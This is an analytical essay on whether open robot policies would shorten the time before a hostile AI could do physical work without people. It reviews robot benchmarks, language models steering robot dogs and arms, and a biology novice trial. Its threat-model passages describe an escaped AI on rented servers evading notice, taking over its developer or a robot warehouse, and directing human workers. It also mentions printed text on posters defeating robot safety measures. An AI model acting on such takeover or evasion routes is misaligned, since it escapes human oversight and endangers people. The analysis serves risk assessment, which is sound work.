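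Weights also cross borders more easily than machines do. The United States has banned imports of Chinese humanoid robots over fears about data security, according to Hindustan Times. A ban on importing machines does not by itself stop an American from downloading a Chinese policy.

### Robots from companies without a software team

A company that can build a good robot arm or humanoid may have nobody who can train a policy. A free policy would let it sell a more useful machine, and if customers bought more machines, an AI would have more robots to control. Hindustan Times reports that LG Electronics plans to launch a humanoid in early 2027 that uses GR00T as its "brain" and runs on NVIDIA's chips.

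LG's case is only moderate evidence that openness increases demand, because LG is developing the robot jointly with NVIDIA and could presumably have licensed a closed model. The effect should be larger for small manufacturers without such a partner. NVIDIA lists a dozen robot makers and AI providers, including 1X and Agility, that are adopting parts of its platform. The parts it names are tools for teleoperation and simulation, so the list doesn't show that these companies' robots run GR00T.

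NVIDIA has a good reason to give GR00T away, since it sells the chips the policy runs on. Companies that make money from hardware often want the software to be free, so open robot policies will probably keep appearing even if developers that sell software stop releasing theirs.

### How far open policies trail closed ones

Fair comparisons with the best closed robot policies are hard to find. Robotics companies such as Skild AI and Generalist AI have published impressive demonstrations, but Nguyen and colleagues say it is still fundamentally challenging to establish how reliable such models are in real conditions. Benchmark rules can also keep closed policies out of public view. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with simulated and real tasks, lets a company test its policy privately, but the company must release everything used in the evaluation to appear on the verified leaderboard.

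The best like-for-like comparison of open and closed models covers general-purpose models that control a robot through software tools, without training on the tasks. In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) connected both kinds of model to the same *harness*, the program that carries out a model's commands and returns pictures and measurements. They tested the models on 42 simulated RoboDojo tasks, with partial credit for incomplete work, and two of them on 19 real tabletop tasks, scoring both sets out of 100.

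| Model | Weights | Simulated tasks | Real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | closed | 51.90 | 80.50 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba) | open | 31.39 | 53.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | open | 27.11 | not tested |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | open | 20.07 | not tested |
| π0.5 | open | 11.44 | 47.75 |

The best open model's score was therefore about 60 per cent of Astra's in simulation and 66 per cent on real tasks. The two robot policies at the bottom are less directly comparable. Their simulated scores come from the RoboDojo leaderboard. On the real tasks, π0.5 had ten hours of demonstrations per task but received only ordinary camera images, while the general models also received depth measurements.

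The gap between open and closed models looks smaller when measured in time. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier closed model, scored 24.04 in Yuan and colleagues' simulated tests, below Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They ran the earlier model on fewer attempts, so the order of the two is uncertain, but open models seem to be roughly one generation behind. None of the Qwen models they tested from before version 3.8 completed any task.

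The harness, the software supporting the model, made an even larger difference than the choice of model. With a different harness, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 1.90 and Astra scored 28.97. Comparisons that give the closed model a better harness exaggerate the gap, and many comparisons don't control for this.

The gap between open robot policies and closed general models nearly disappears outside the laboratory. In 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, Nguyen and colleagues found that three leading AI agents available only through their developers' servers did about as well as five vision-language-action models (VLAs), including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. All of the systems struggled to finish tasks reliably, which made it easier for the agents to match the VLAs.

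Open releases also do well on RoboArena, another ranking of robot policies. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reports that in June 2026 a policy from NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 family, which the company markets as open, ranked first for two days before a startup called Spirit AI overtook it by 1,924 points to 1,881. These rankings may be a poor guide to the policies that robotics companies keep private.

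### When a download would make a difference

A download can save an AI time only if it has robots to run the policy on and no equally quick way to get a controller as good. Let B be the date when the AI has enough bodies that are good enough for the work, P the date when a good enough policy becomes public, and A the earliest date when the AI could get such a controller in some other way. Without open policies, the robots could start work at the later of B and A. An open policy would change that date by:

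time saved = A − (the later of B and P), or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose bodies are the main obstacle, as Lee believes, and robots with adequate hands arrive in 2045. An open policy published in 2030 saves no time if the AI could get its own controller by 2032, because it would still have to wait thirteen years for the robots. If instead the robots are ready in 2028 and the AI couldn't get its own controller until 2035, a policy published in 2030 saves five years. If the AI could train its own controller by 2030, the policy again saves no time. These dates are invented, and real policies improve gradually, but the examples show why people can agree about how good open policies are and still disagree about whether releasing them matters.

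Release could also move B. If free software increased robot sales enough to bring adequate bodies forward from 2045 to 2042, the AI could start three years sooner, even though the policy itself saved no time. If hardware is the bottleneck, openness could matter mainly by increasing demand for robots.

How early A comes depends on the AI's resources. *LM-X* (Lou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 6-billion-parameter policy that compares well with GR00T N1.7. The training used more than 20,000 hours of recordings from real robots and 64 NVIDIA B200 processors for 20 days, or about 31,000 processor-hours. At $5 an hour, the final run would cost about $150,000. Recording 20,000 hours would take ten people a year, plus robots and supervision. A large company could easily afford this, as could an AI that controlled one. An escaped copy running on rented servers would have trouble getting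 the money and more trouble getting the staff, since ten people operating robots all day are easier to notice than a file download.

LM-X also built on an earlier release, an open vision-language model that NVIDIA had published. A ban on all open releases would have raised the cost of training LM-X much more than a ban on open robot policies alone. The narrower ban would also have left Qwen3.8-Flash-Next available, and that model scored better on RoboDojo than either open robot policy in the table. General-purpose models with open weights are becoming robot policies themselves, so it may no longer be possible to restrict one without restricting the other.

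A hostile AI as capable as Astra could control robots without a policy, but slowly. Yuan and colleagues found that one simulated task took Astra 12.5 minutes even when it planned its next step while the arm was moving. An average attempt cost $21.29 at public prices, compared with $1.09 for Qwen. A VLA is small and quick enough to repeat a movement all day, so downloading one would still help an AI with a lot of routine work. But an AI that had taken over its own developer might find better controllers on the company's servers than on the internet.

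Open release would therefore most help AIs that plan well but have little money or computing, and the people who help them. It matters more for an early, poorly equipped takeover attempt than for whether AIs could last without people. Replacing everyone would take millions of robots or more, and AIs that controlled that many could surely train policies for them. By then, open release would mainly have affected how quickly the whole industry reached that point.

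Bringing the date forward could still be important, but how important depends heavily on whether Cotra or Lee is right. Two years would be 20% to 40% of the five to ten years that Cotra thinks may remain before AI is self-sufficient, but only 4% of Lee's fifty years.

### What open release makes easier

Yuan and colleagues write that work on closed models that control robots has been limited to designing harnesses for them, because only the companies that own the models can train them further. High prices also discourage large experiments.

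Open weights allow some safety research. Lou and colleagues trained LM-X to estimate, while it moves, how well the task is going and how reliable its next command is. These signals gave an average of 1.54 seconds' warning of a failure, which could be enough for a program to stop an arm, though too short for most people to react. Adding such signals requires changing the model's internal structure, which is possible only with the weights.

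Open weights also let outsiders test the same policy in many places. Nguyen and colleagues retrained every VLA in their trials on the same 100 demonstrations for each of 20 tasks, and published the demonstrations so that others could check the results. Independent testing could also uncover attacks. Alt and colleagues describe trials with real robots in which text on posters and bags got past safety measures, even when the lighting and viewing angle changed. People with the weights can search for such weaknesses before a robot is sold, but an attacker can search the same weights in private.

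Open policies should also help smaller companies compete, because free software lowers one barrier to entry. Alt and colleagues expect physical AI to concentrate economic power, because robot fleets need factories, access to supply chains and repair services, and these needs favour a few very large firms. They also worry that a coup would become easier if a handful of people commanded automated forces. Factories remain expensive even when the software is free, and NVIDIA names large datasets, simulation, computing and validation as further costs that can hold developers back.

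Having more robot makers would also make it harder for an AI to gain control of most robots by taking over one company. That protection would be weaker if the companies all fine-tuned the same few open models, because their robots might share hidden flaws. A poster that fooled one company's robots might then fool the others' as well.

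## Laboratory trials of open robot policies

In 2026 several groups tested open policies on real robots, and π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 completed from under 2 per cent to 54 per cent of their attempts. Much of that range seems to come from which tasks the researchers chose and how they retrained the policies, so a success rate means little without the details of the experiment.

### Familiar tasks on real arms

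The cheapest test, which a student could repeat, is *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It put a small arm that costs about $200 into a photographer's light box with two cameras. The whole kit costs about $1,050. A person drove the arm through ten tabletop tasks, such as folding a towel, stacking blocks and pressing a button a given number of times, and recorded each task 50 times. The team fine-tuned four VLAs on the 500 recordings and trained three smaller policies on them from scratch. Each policy then attempted each task five times, with the objects laid out to match reference photographs.

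π0.5 completed 27 of its 50 attempts, or 54 per cent. Its predecessor π0 managed 34 per cent, and the policies trained from scratch between 12 and 18. Starting from a downloaded model helped a lot here, although another VLA, X-VLA, reached only 14 per cent. Soft objects were easier than hard ones. π0.5 folded the towel five times out of five but stacked the blocks only twice, because a block slips if the gripper closes on it badly.

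Someone who had never used the kit then built a second copy elsewhere. On five of the easier tasks, π0.5 succeeded 17 times out of 25 on the copy, compared with 18 on the original. Results from different laboratories can therefore be comparable if they all use the same set-up, but laboratories rarely do this.

Lou and colleagues used much more expensive robots and more training. They compared their own model, LM-X, with GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 on seven tasks across four robot bodies. They fine-tuned each policy on 500 to 1,200 recordings per task and gave it 20 attempts. Average success rates were 73.5 per cent for LM-X, 50.7 for GR00T N1.7 and 36.4 for π0.5, but results varied widely between tasks. In one task, the robot had to push a tip measuring 3 by 5 millimetres into a slot and then line up two small screw tips with their holes. LM-X did this 16 times out of 20, GR00T four times and π0.5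 never. π0.5 did best of the three at fitting a battery, with ten successes.

Developers who test their own model against other people's have an interest in the result, and may know better how to tune their own. The results table also has an error, listing LM-X's lead over GR00T on the insertion task as 40 points when the success rates beside it differ by 60.

*RoboDojo* describes a harder test, which its designers say they run without company funding. It has 18 real tasks, six on each of three two-armed robots. The team fine-tuned each policy on 100 recordings per task and gave it ten attempts at each. Three people scored the videos under a double-blind protocol. π0.5 succeeded in 23 of its 180 attempts (12.8 per cent) and GR00T N1.7 in three (1.7 per cent). π0.5 stacked bowls six times out of ten, but never plugged in a charger, hung up the mugs or put the cap on a pen.

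GR00T N1.7 did much better than π0.5 in Lou and colleagues' tests and much worse in *RoboDojo*. One possible reason is that GR00T needs more recordings to adapt to a new robot, but this is a guess, because the tasks, robots and training settings all differed. Someone choosing between the two policies could not tell from these results which is better.

*Beyond Data Scaling* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much the choice of tasks matters. It describes VLAct, an open policy trained on public robot data with 16 processors. On a real arm, VLAct completed 92.5 per cent of attempts at four short tasks, including taking a carrot out of a pot and putting a pen in a cup. With two arms, it averaged 72 per cent on jobs such as folding trousers. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, it succeeded 7.6 per cent of the time.

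Results can differ just as much between simulated benchmarks. π0.5 reaches 82.7 per cent on RoboTwin 2.0, a two-armed benchmark, when it has plenty of recordings to train on. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, it reaches 6.91 per cent.

### Unfamiliar tasks

All the successes so far followed fine-tuning on the task itself. A machine that had to run a power station without people would keep encountering situations that nobody had recorded as training data.

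Huang and colleagues changed eight of their ten tasks after training. When they changed the colour, shape or number of the objects, π0.5's successes fell from 17 to 12 in 25 attempts. When they changed how many times the robot had to repeat an action, its successes fell from five to two in 15 attempts. When they asked for a certain number of shakes of pepper, the policies kept shaking and never put the pepper down. A policy that receives only the latest camera images cannot count the shakes, because a pepper pot looks the same after two shakes as after four.

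The clearest test of new tasks took place in simulation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks with 200 recordings of each, which took about two hours on one processor. They then tested it 125 times on each of those tasks and on each of 23 others. It succeeded 59.07 per cent of the time on the tasks it had trained on and 24 per cent on the rest. Among the new tasks, it succeeded 28.74 per cent of the time on those that shared objects or movements with the old ones and 16.96 per cent on the entirely new ones. Despite the large fall, its success on entirely new tasks shows that it had learned something general.

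Zhang and colleagues also looked for a cause. They blurred random patches of the camera images and measured how far the predicted movement shifted, to find which parts of the picture the policy was using. The more background there was in the most influential tenth of the image, the lower the success rate, with a correlation of −0.77. They chose a tenth because it gave the strongest correlation of the five cut-offs they tried, so the figure slightly overstates the relationship. But it fits the RoboDojo team's simulation results, in which π0.5's score, which includes partial credit, fell from 20.92 to 5.82 when the team varied the lighting, background and clutter.

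| Trial | Setting | Tasks | Attempts per task | Recordings per task | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, familiar | real | 10 | 5 | 50 | 54% | not tested |
| Huang and colleagues, altered | real | 8 | 5 | none of the altered versions | 35% | not tested |
| Lou and colleagues | real | 7 | 20 | 500–1,200 | 36.4% | 50.7% |
| *RoboDojo* | real | 18 | 10 | 100 | 12.8% | 1.7% |
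| *RoboDojo* | simulated | 42 | 150 | 100, for 34 tasks | 6.91% | 1.31% |
| Zhang and colleagues, familiar | simulated | 18 | 125 | 200 | 59.07% | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues, new | simulated | 23 | 125 | none | 24% | not tested |

Some results with unfamiliar objects were good. VLAct put objects it had not trained on into a cup, and took others out of a pot, in 90 per cent of attempts. Picking up a new object in a practised way is much easier than working out a new task.

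Results on RoboDojo's simulated tasks show the same division, and how quickly it is changing. On 3 July 2026 the best policy succeeded 8.8 per cent of the time. By 24 August, according to the leaderboard that Yang and colleagues reproduce, a policy called DM0.5 had reached 19.34 per cent. Xiaomi's open model rose from 4.18 to 13.93 per cent from one version to the next. Most of DM0.5's lead came from tasks that need memory, where it reached 47.44 per cent and no other policy passed 13. On tasks that policies cannot train on, the best result rose only from 1.67 to 3.58 per cent, while people operating the simulated robot through virtual-reality equipment reached 79.75 per cent.

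### How little a small trial establishes

π0.5 folded the towel five times out of five. If its true success rate is p, the chance of five successes in a row is p⁵. A rate of 55 per cent would still produce a perfect score one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Statisticians usually treat anything less likely than that as ruled out, so five out of five tells us, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the true rate is at least 55 per cent. For n attempts without a failure, the lowest rate that remains plausible is 0.05^(1/n).

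| Attempts, all successful | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

Showing a success rate of at least 99 per cent takes about 300 attempts without a failure, and showing 99.9 per cent takes about 3,000. Any failure raises the number needed. At one attempt a minute, 300 attempts would take five hours and 3,000 would take fifty, with somebody resetting the scene each time. This helps explain why laboratories stop at ten or twenty.

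The towel result is also the best of ten, which makes it weaker evidence than the formula suggests. A policy with a true success rate of 54 per cent on each of the ten tasks would score five out of five on at least one of them more than a third of the time. A video of that task alone would make the policy look more reliable than it is.

Comparisons between policies are unreliable for the same reason. On the battery task, the three policies in the LM-X trial succeeded seven, eight and ten times out of 20. Ten out of 20 is compatible with any true rate from about 27 to 73 per cent, a range that includes the other two scores, so the trial can't show which policy is best at fitting batteries. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one trained copy of each model and give no confidence intervals. Their overall result is much more reliable, because each policy made 140 attempts and the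 gap between LM-X and GR00T is 23 points.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that conditions stay the same, so more attempts in one setting do not show how a policy will perform in another. Three hundred folded towels in one light box would show that the policy is reliable in that light box. It could still fail every time in a room with a patterned tablecloth, as the effect of changing the scenery suggests. Simulations make it easy to run 125 or 150 attempts and get a precise figure, but that figure applies to a simulated world that only approximates contact between objects.

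Expert human operators controlling the same real arms had a 100 per cent success rate across all 18 RoboDojo tasks, which is a useful baseline for the policies. If the operators made ten attempts at each task, as the policies did, their true success rate was very probably above 98 per cent.

### Whether dexterity needs a sense of touch

That last result matters to an argument about why robots are clumsy, made by Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He is pessimistic about humanoids largely because they lack a human sense of touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which people use to tell whether a cup is slipping or a screw has caught its thread. A network can't learn from a signal that is missing from its training data, so Brooks thinks more recordings without touch will not help.

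If Brooks is right, open policies will do little to weaken the dependence argument for a long time, because better versions of the same software would still hit the same limit.

Binder, who has also counted the tasks that need hands, has three replies. One is that people teleoperating robots already do delicate jobs through grippers with very little sense of touch. The recordings of the RoboDojo operators, for example, contain camera images and arm positions but no touch data. If the equipment passed any resistance back to the operators' hands, it would have given them only a crude sense of force, far less than a hand's 17,000 receptors provide. Yet they plugged in the charger and capped the pen every time, while the best policy never did either on the same arms.

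That is strong evidence that the arms were good enough for those tasks and the software was not, which favours Cotra's view of the bottleneck over Lee's. It is weaker evidence about physical work in general, because the designers could only include tasks that people had managed to demonstrate on those arms, which would have ruled out any job that needs fingertips.

Results from the simulated version of the benchmark give some support to both sides. Three experts, each with over 1,000 hours of practice, used virtual-reality equipment that let them feel little or nothing when one simulated object touched another. They still completed 64 per cent of the precision tasks, such as sliding tubes into narrow holes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best policy in August. But precision was the worst of their five categories. This would be expected if touch helped with fine work, although poor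 depth perception in a headset could have the same effect.

Binder's other replies concern people who have lost some or all of the feeling in their hands. People with numb fingers fumble and slow down, as in Brooks's own example of someone with anaesthetised fingertips struggling to light a match, but they can still do a great deal. Some amputees use a split hook, a prosthesis with two metal prongs that the wearer opens by pulling a cable with the shoulder. It has no touch receptors, yet skilled users can dress, cook and handle tools with it. If people can do these things with two prongs and their eyesight, a robot may not need anything close to a human hand.

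These replies show that a controller as good as a human brain can manage without much touch. But Brooks's claim is about learning, and there the comparison gives Binder less support. The person with numb fingers spent decades learning how objects behave while they could still feel them, and can guess from sight when a match is about to snap. Even the split hook passes some force back through the cable. A robot policy has to learn the same things from pictures alone, or from someone else's movements.

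LM-X's insertion task is the best evidence in these trials that a policy can do so, at least for one narrow job. Without any touch signal, the model seated a part with millimetres of clearance in 16 of 20 attempts, after training on hundreds of recordings of that exact assembly. This kind of skill would be useful in factories, which repeat the same assembly thousands of times, but much less useful to a robot looking for a broken cable in a flooded basement.

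The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a more varied test, the Humanoid Olympic Games. It has household tasks in five groups: opening doors, doing laundry, using tools, working with the fingertips, and handling wet or greasy things. Each group has a bronze, a silver and a gold task. The tasks include going through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich, using a key, peeling an orange and washing a greasy pan. Most people do these things without thinking. Many of the tasks seem to depend on touch, so they are a fair test of whether cameras are enough.

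Physical Intelligence has since shown robots with simple two-fingered grippers doing several of the tasks, including using a key and washing the pan. Binder counts this progress against Brooks, and it should make anyone who thought such tasks required sensitive hands less confident. It is weaker evidence about open policies, because the company trained specially on each task and used a newer model than the π0 and π0.5 it had released. A list of household chores also favours jobs that a robot can do slowly and fail at without causing harm. A better test of Brooks's claim would be a job where the robot can't rely on sight, such as finding a dropped nut behind an engine.

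### From an attempt to a shift

Laboratory trials bear on the second premise of the dependence argument, that machines cannot do most physical work without people. They show how much of that work a policy can do when given a suitable arm and some recordings, an amount that started low and is rising quickly. They do not show whether a robot can keep doing the work, because in each of the real trials a person laid out the objects before every attempt.

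Retrying could partly make up for a low success rate, but only if the robot notices that it has failed and the failure leaves everything where it was. If attempts were independent, a policy that succeeded 54 per cent of the time would finish a task within three attempts about 90 per cent of the time, and the delay might not matter to an AI with thousands of arms. But a block that slips from the gripper may roll out of reach, and a robot cannot retry with a silicon wafer it has dropped.

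Detecting a failure may be easier than recovering from it. LM-X's running estimate of its progress fell when the robot abandoned an object without grasping it, but Lou and colleagues have not yet used the estimate to make the robot recover. In their trials, as in the others, the attempt ended at that point and a person put the objects back.

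## Experiments in which language models control robots or guide people

In the laboratory trials, people chose each task, noticed when the robot had failed and put the objects back. An AI that used robots against people's wishes would have to do all of that itself, and several experiments since 2025 have tested whether language models can. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran most of these experiments and advised the startup Andon Labs on another. Anthropic has an interest in the results because it sells the models it tested. Its Frontier Red Team, which did the work, also has a reason to find dangerous abilities because its job is to look for them. The reports are still useful because they describe the failures in as much detail as the successes.

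### Four ways to control a robot

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested twelve general-purpose language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba. They connected the models to robots in four ways:

1. *Direct control*: the model chooses every low-level action, such as the force at each joint.
2. *Programmatic control*: the model writes a Python program that turns sensor readings into actions, and the program runs the robot.
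3. *Reinforcement learning supervision*: the model sets up a training process in which a small network learns by trial and error, then puts that network in charge of the robot.
4. *Policy control*: the model sends higher-level commands, often in ordinary language, to a policy that somebody else has trained.

An AI that downloads an open robot policy gets policy control, so comparing this method with the others shows how much the download adds.

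Most of the robots existed only in simulation. They included a robot dog with 12 joints (the Unitree Go2), a humanoid with 29 (the Unitree G1), an arm with seven joints on a fixed base, and simple devices such as a pendulum and a pair of pinball flippers. The team also ran a few tests on a real Go2.

Newer models did much better than older ones. On a combined measure that left out the navigation tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.389 and Claude Opus 4, which is about a year older, scored 0.115. On the simplest devices, most newer models were little better than older ones at the first attempt, but they learned more from their failures. This weakens AI Impacts' point that people would notice an AI practising industrial skills, because the AI could practise in a simulator without anyone seeing a robot move. However, it would learn only what the simulator gets right.

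### Legs

Keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second. A language model that answers without reasoning first sends one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so it would have to run 200 to 400 times faster. A humanoid that started to fall would probably hit the floor before the second command arrived. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation while each model generated its next command, to find out what the models could do if speed were not a limit.

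Even with the pauses, direct control mostly failed. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the robot dog balanced but could not make it stand up. Writing a program to control the dog worked better. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview each wrote one that balanced it for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to show stable control. But when the dog started in random positions, sometimes on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to its feet.

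No model got the humanoid up from the floor. A model usually had 35 attempts with each method, so its true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 8 per cent. The newer models improved only at keeping the humanoid upright when it was already standing.

The models also tried training small networks to make the dog and the humanoid stand up. Each model had four hours, one processor and, by default, 32 copies of the simulation. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview produced the most competent policies. Roboticists often train such policies with thousands of copies running at once, so the test is only weak evidence of what an AI with plenty of computing power could train.

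In these tests, a pretrained policy removed most of the difficulty by moving the robot dog's legs, so the model controlled only the dog's speed and turning. Berman and colleagues say that such policies are widely available for most commercial four-legged robots. The models attempted eleven navigation tasks, such as walking to a table marked with a blue X, finding a hidden ball and getting through a maze. Mythos Preview did best, with 54 points out of 100.

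The models' main weakness was keeping track of where the robot was. A compass reading helped in every version of the test, while extra pictures mostly did not. On one long course, the models had to plan every movement from a map before setting off, and neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed it even after twenty practice runs. Losing track of the robot's position would be a serious handicap in an unfamiliar building. In a factory, the problem might be cheap to fix, since the owner could install beacons that report each robot's position.

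The models made similar mistakes on a real Go2. Opus 4.6 detected a small bin ahead, judged it to be safely off to the left, and walked the robot into it. The robot's leg caught the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. Every model that attempted a lap of the office corridors failed. There were too few runs to measure performance, but they were consistent with the simulated results.

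Berman and colleagues conclude that current language models cannot control a humanoid without a pretrained policy, so a model that can't download one can't use the robot. Such controllers already exist, including the one that kept the humanoid balanced in NVIDIA's GR00T example.

### An arm

An arm on a fixed base can't fall over, so a slow model can control it. Berman and colleagues did not pause the simulation for this test. Each model saw pictures of a simulated kitchen and readings from the gripper's force sensors, and told the hand how to move. It attempted 40 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on the stove, five times each.

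Under direct control, the models completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of the tasks. The best result, by Mythos Preview, was 11 successes in 200 attempts. Newer models were much more likely than Opus 4 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it, but they usually failed after that.

A simple tool increased Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks from 6 to 32 per cent. The model could move a red cross over the picture from the gripper's camera, and the tool would identify the object under the cross and give its distance. Depth maps and pictures with labelled objects made little difference, perhaps because the model had to find the relevant information in them itself.

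The July results, including the figure of 5.5 per cent, are a poor guide to what the strongest language models can now do with a robot arm. The closest thing to a check on them is a later comparison by Yuan and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra, with better tools and no robot policy, outscored π0.5 on real tabletop tasks. Astra was still far too slow for routine work.

### Why a supervisor can make a policy worse

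Berman and colleagues then gave the language models a pretrained policy for the same kitchen tasks. They used MolmoAct, an open VLA from the Allen Institute for AI. At each step, MolmoAct proposed a movement, and the language model could accept it, change it or replace it.

Every model did far better supervising the robot policy MolmoAct than controlling the robot directly, but substantially worse than MolmoAct did alone. The best supervisors preserved most of the policy's performance, while older models made it much worse. More capable models were not always better supervisors. For example, Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It too often overrode MolmoAct when the policy would have succeeded alone.

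A little arithmetic explains why this happens. Let v be the policy's success rate alone, d the share of its successes that the supervisor spoils, and r the share of its failures that the supervisor rescues. Then:

success rate with a supervisor = v(1 − d) + (1 − v)r.

The supervisor helps only if (1 − v)r is greater than vd, where v is the policy's success rate without the supervisor, r is the share of failures the supervisor rescues, and d is the share of successes it spoils. Suppose it rescues one failure in five. If the policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time, there are few failures to rescue, so the supervisor must spoil fewer than about one success in 45 to help. If the policy succeeds half the time, the supervisor breaks even when it spoils one success in five.

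On kitchen tasks that MolmoAct had learned, a supervising language model could lower its success rate considerably. Berman and colleagues also invented three tasks that MolmoAct never completed in their trials, so supervision could not lower its success rate on those. On these new tasks, MolmoAct did better with Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 supervising than it did alone, and it did best with Mythos Preview. The gain was small, and each model had only 36 attempts, but this is the clearest case in these experiments of a language model and a robot policy doing together what the policy could not do alone.

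The newer models also began to detect when the policy was wrong. Berman and colleagues counted how often each model used MolmoAct's proposed movement unchanged. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did so about as often on the new tasks, where MolmoAct was failing, as on the familiar ones. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 followed MolmoAct much less on the new tasks, although they often couldn't find a better movement.

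The low success rates of policies on real robots favour supervision. π0.5 has a success rate of 12.8 per cent on RoboDojo's real tasks, so a supervisor that rescued even 5 per cent of its failures could spoil a third of its successes without lowering that rate. An AI could also spoil fewer successes by intervening only when something went wrong. It would need to recognise when that happened, and a signal like LM-X's running estimate of its own progress could help.

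Berman and colleagues draw a similar lesson for safety testing. A model that can use a competent controller can act in the physical world without moving a robot's joints itself, so testing the model alone will understate what it can do. Open release makes such controllers available to any model.

### Project Fetch

An AI using second-hand or stolen robots would have to connect to them and get them working before it could control them. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested this with robot dogs in August 2025. Anthropic randomly split eight employees, none with much experience of robots, into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet. Over one day, both teams tried to make a robot dog bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program of their own, and finally without anyone steering.

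The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. Websites described several methods, some wrong, and the team without Claude abandoned the easiest one after reading bad advice. That team made so little progress that the organisers gave it a hint. It was quicker at some other tasks, including writing its first control program, though the program was harder to use.

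In *Project Fetch* (June 2026), Ilie, Freeman and Troy reported a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried most of the same tasks by itself. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, approved each command and told the model when to start the next task. The results are averages of three runs.

| | Four tasks that everyone completed | Those four and one more |
|---|---|---|
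| Four people without Claude | 361 minutes | not completed |
| Four people with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

Opus 4.7 was therefore about 20 times as fast as the better human team. Less than a year earlier, Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone. Like the team without Claude, it got stuck on connecting to the robot. Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic had made no special effort in between to improve its models at robotics.

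The times are for programming tasks, which were to read the camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), write a program for steering, track the robot's path and recognise the ball in a picture. The robot's own software, not Opus 4.7, handled the low-level work of moving the legs.

The model still failed the last task, fetching the ball without a person steering. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the grass but could not control where it went. A person with a controller could control the ball after some practice by watching it drift and correcting the next push. One of Anthropic's researchers, who had more experience with robots, did write a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of it. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could probably write one too, given more time and help.

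The result removes one reason for an AI to depend on human experts. An AI that had taken over a warehouse of robots from an unfamiliar manufacturer might not need an engineer to connect to them. It would still need people, or better control, for work that involves pushing, gripping or fitting things. An open policy could provide that control.

One good run may overstate how soon models will control robots reliably. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes Drone-Bench, a set of drone-flying tasks that Andon Labs created in consultation with Anthropic and ran itself. Across ten simulated runs, the best model matched a human-built baseline at least once on four of five tasks, but matched it on average on only three. Models take about six months to go from first doing a task once to doing it consistently. That is short even compared with Cotra's forecast of five to ten years, but matching the baseline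 on average is much easier than working for thousands of attempts without a failure.

### Novices in a laboratory

An AI could also get people to do physical work for it, as Lee accepts. How well this would work depends partly on how much a language model can help someone do unfamiliar physical tasks.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model how a biologist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only instruction was safety training and four hours on how to use language models. All of them could use the internet, and half could also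 use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference.

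Language models may still have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21. After seeing how few people had finished, they also pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

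The trial found no benefit, but it was too small to rule one out. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the other group to finish. So few did that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to AI-directed labour. The novices in the trial chose what to ask, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded a picture, so the models often had no view of the bench. An AI that directed a worker would watch through a camera and point out mistakes it saw. Both groups said that YouTube helped them more than any one language model, which suggests that seeing a technique is better than reading about it, but an AI could also show its workers videos.

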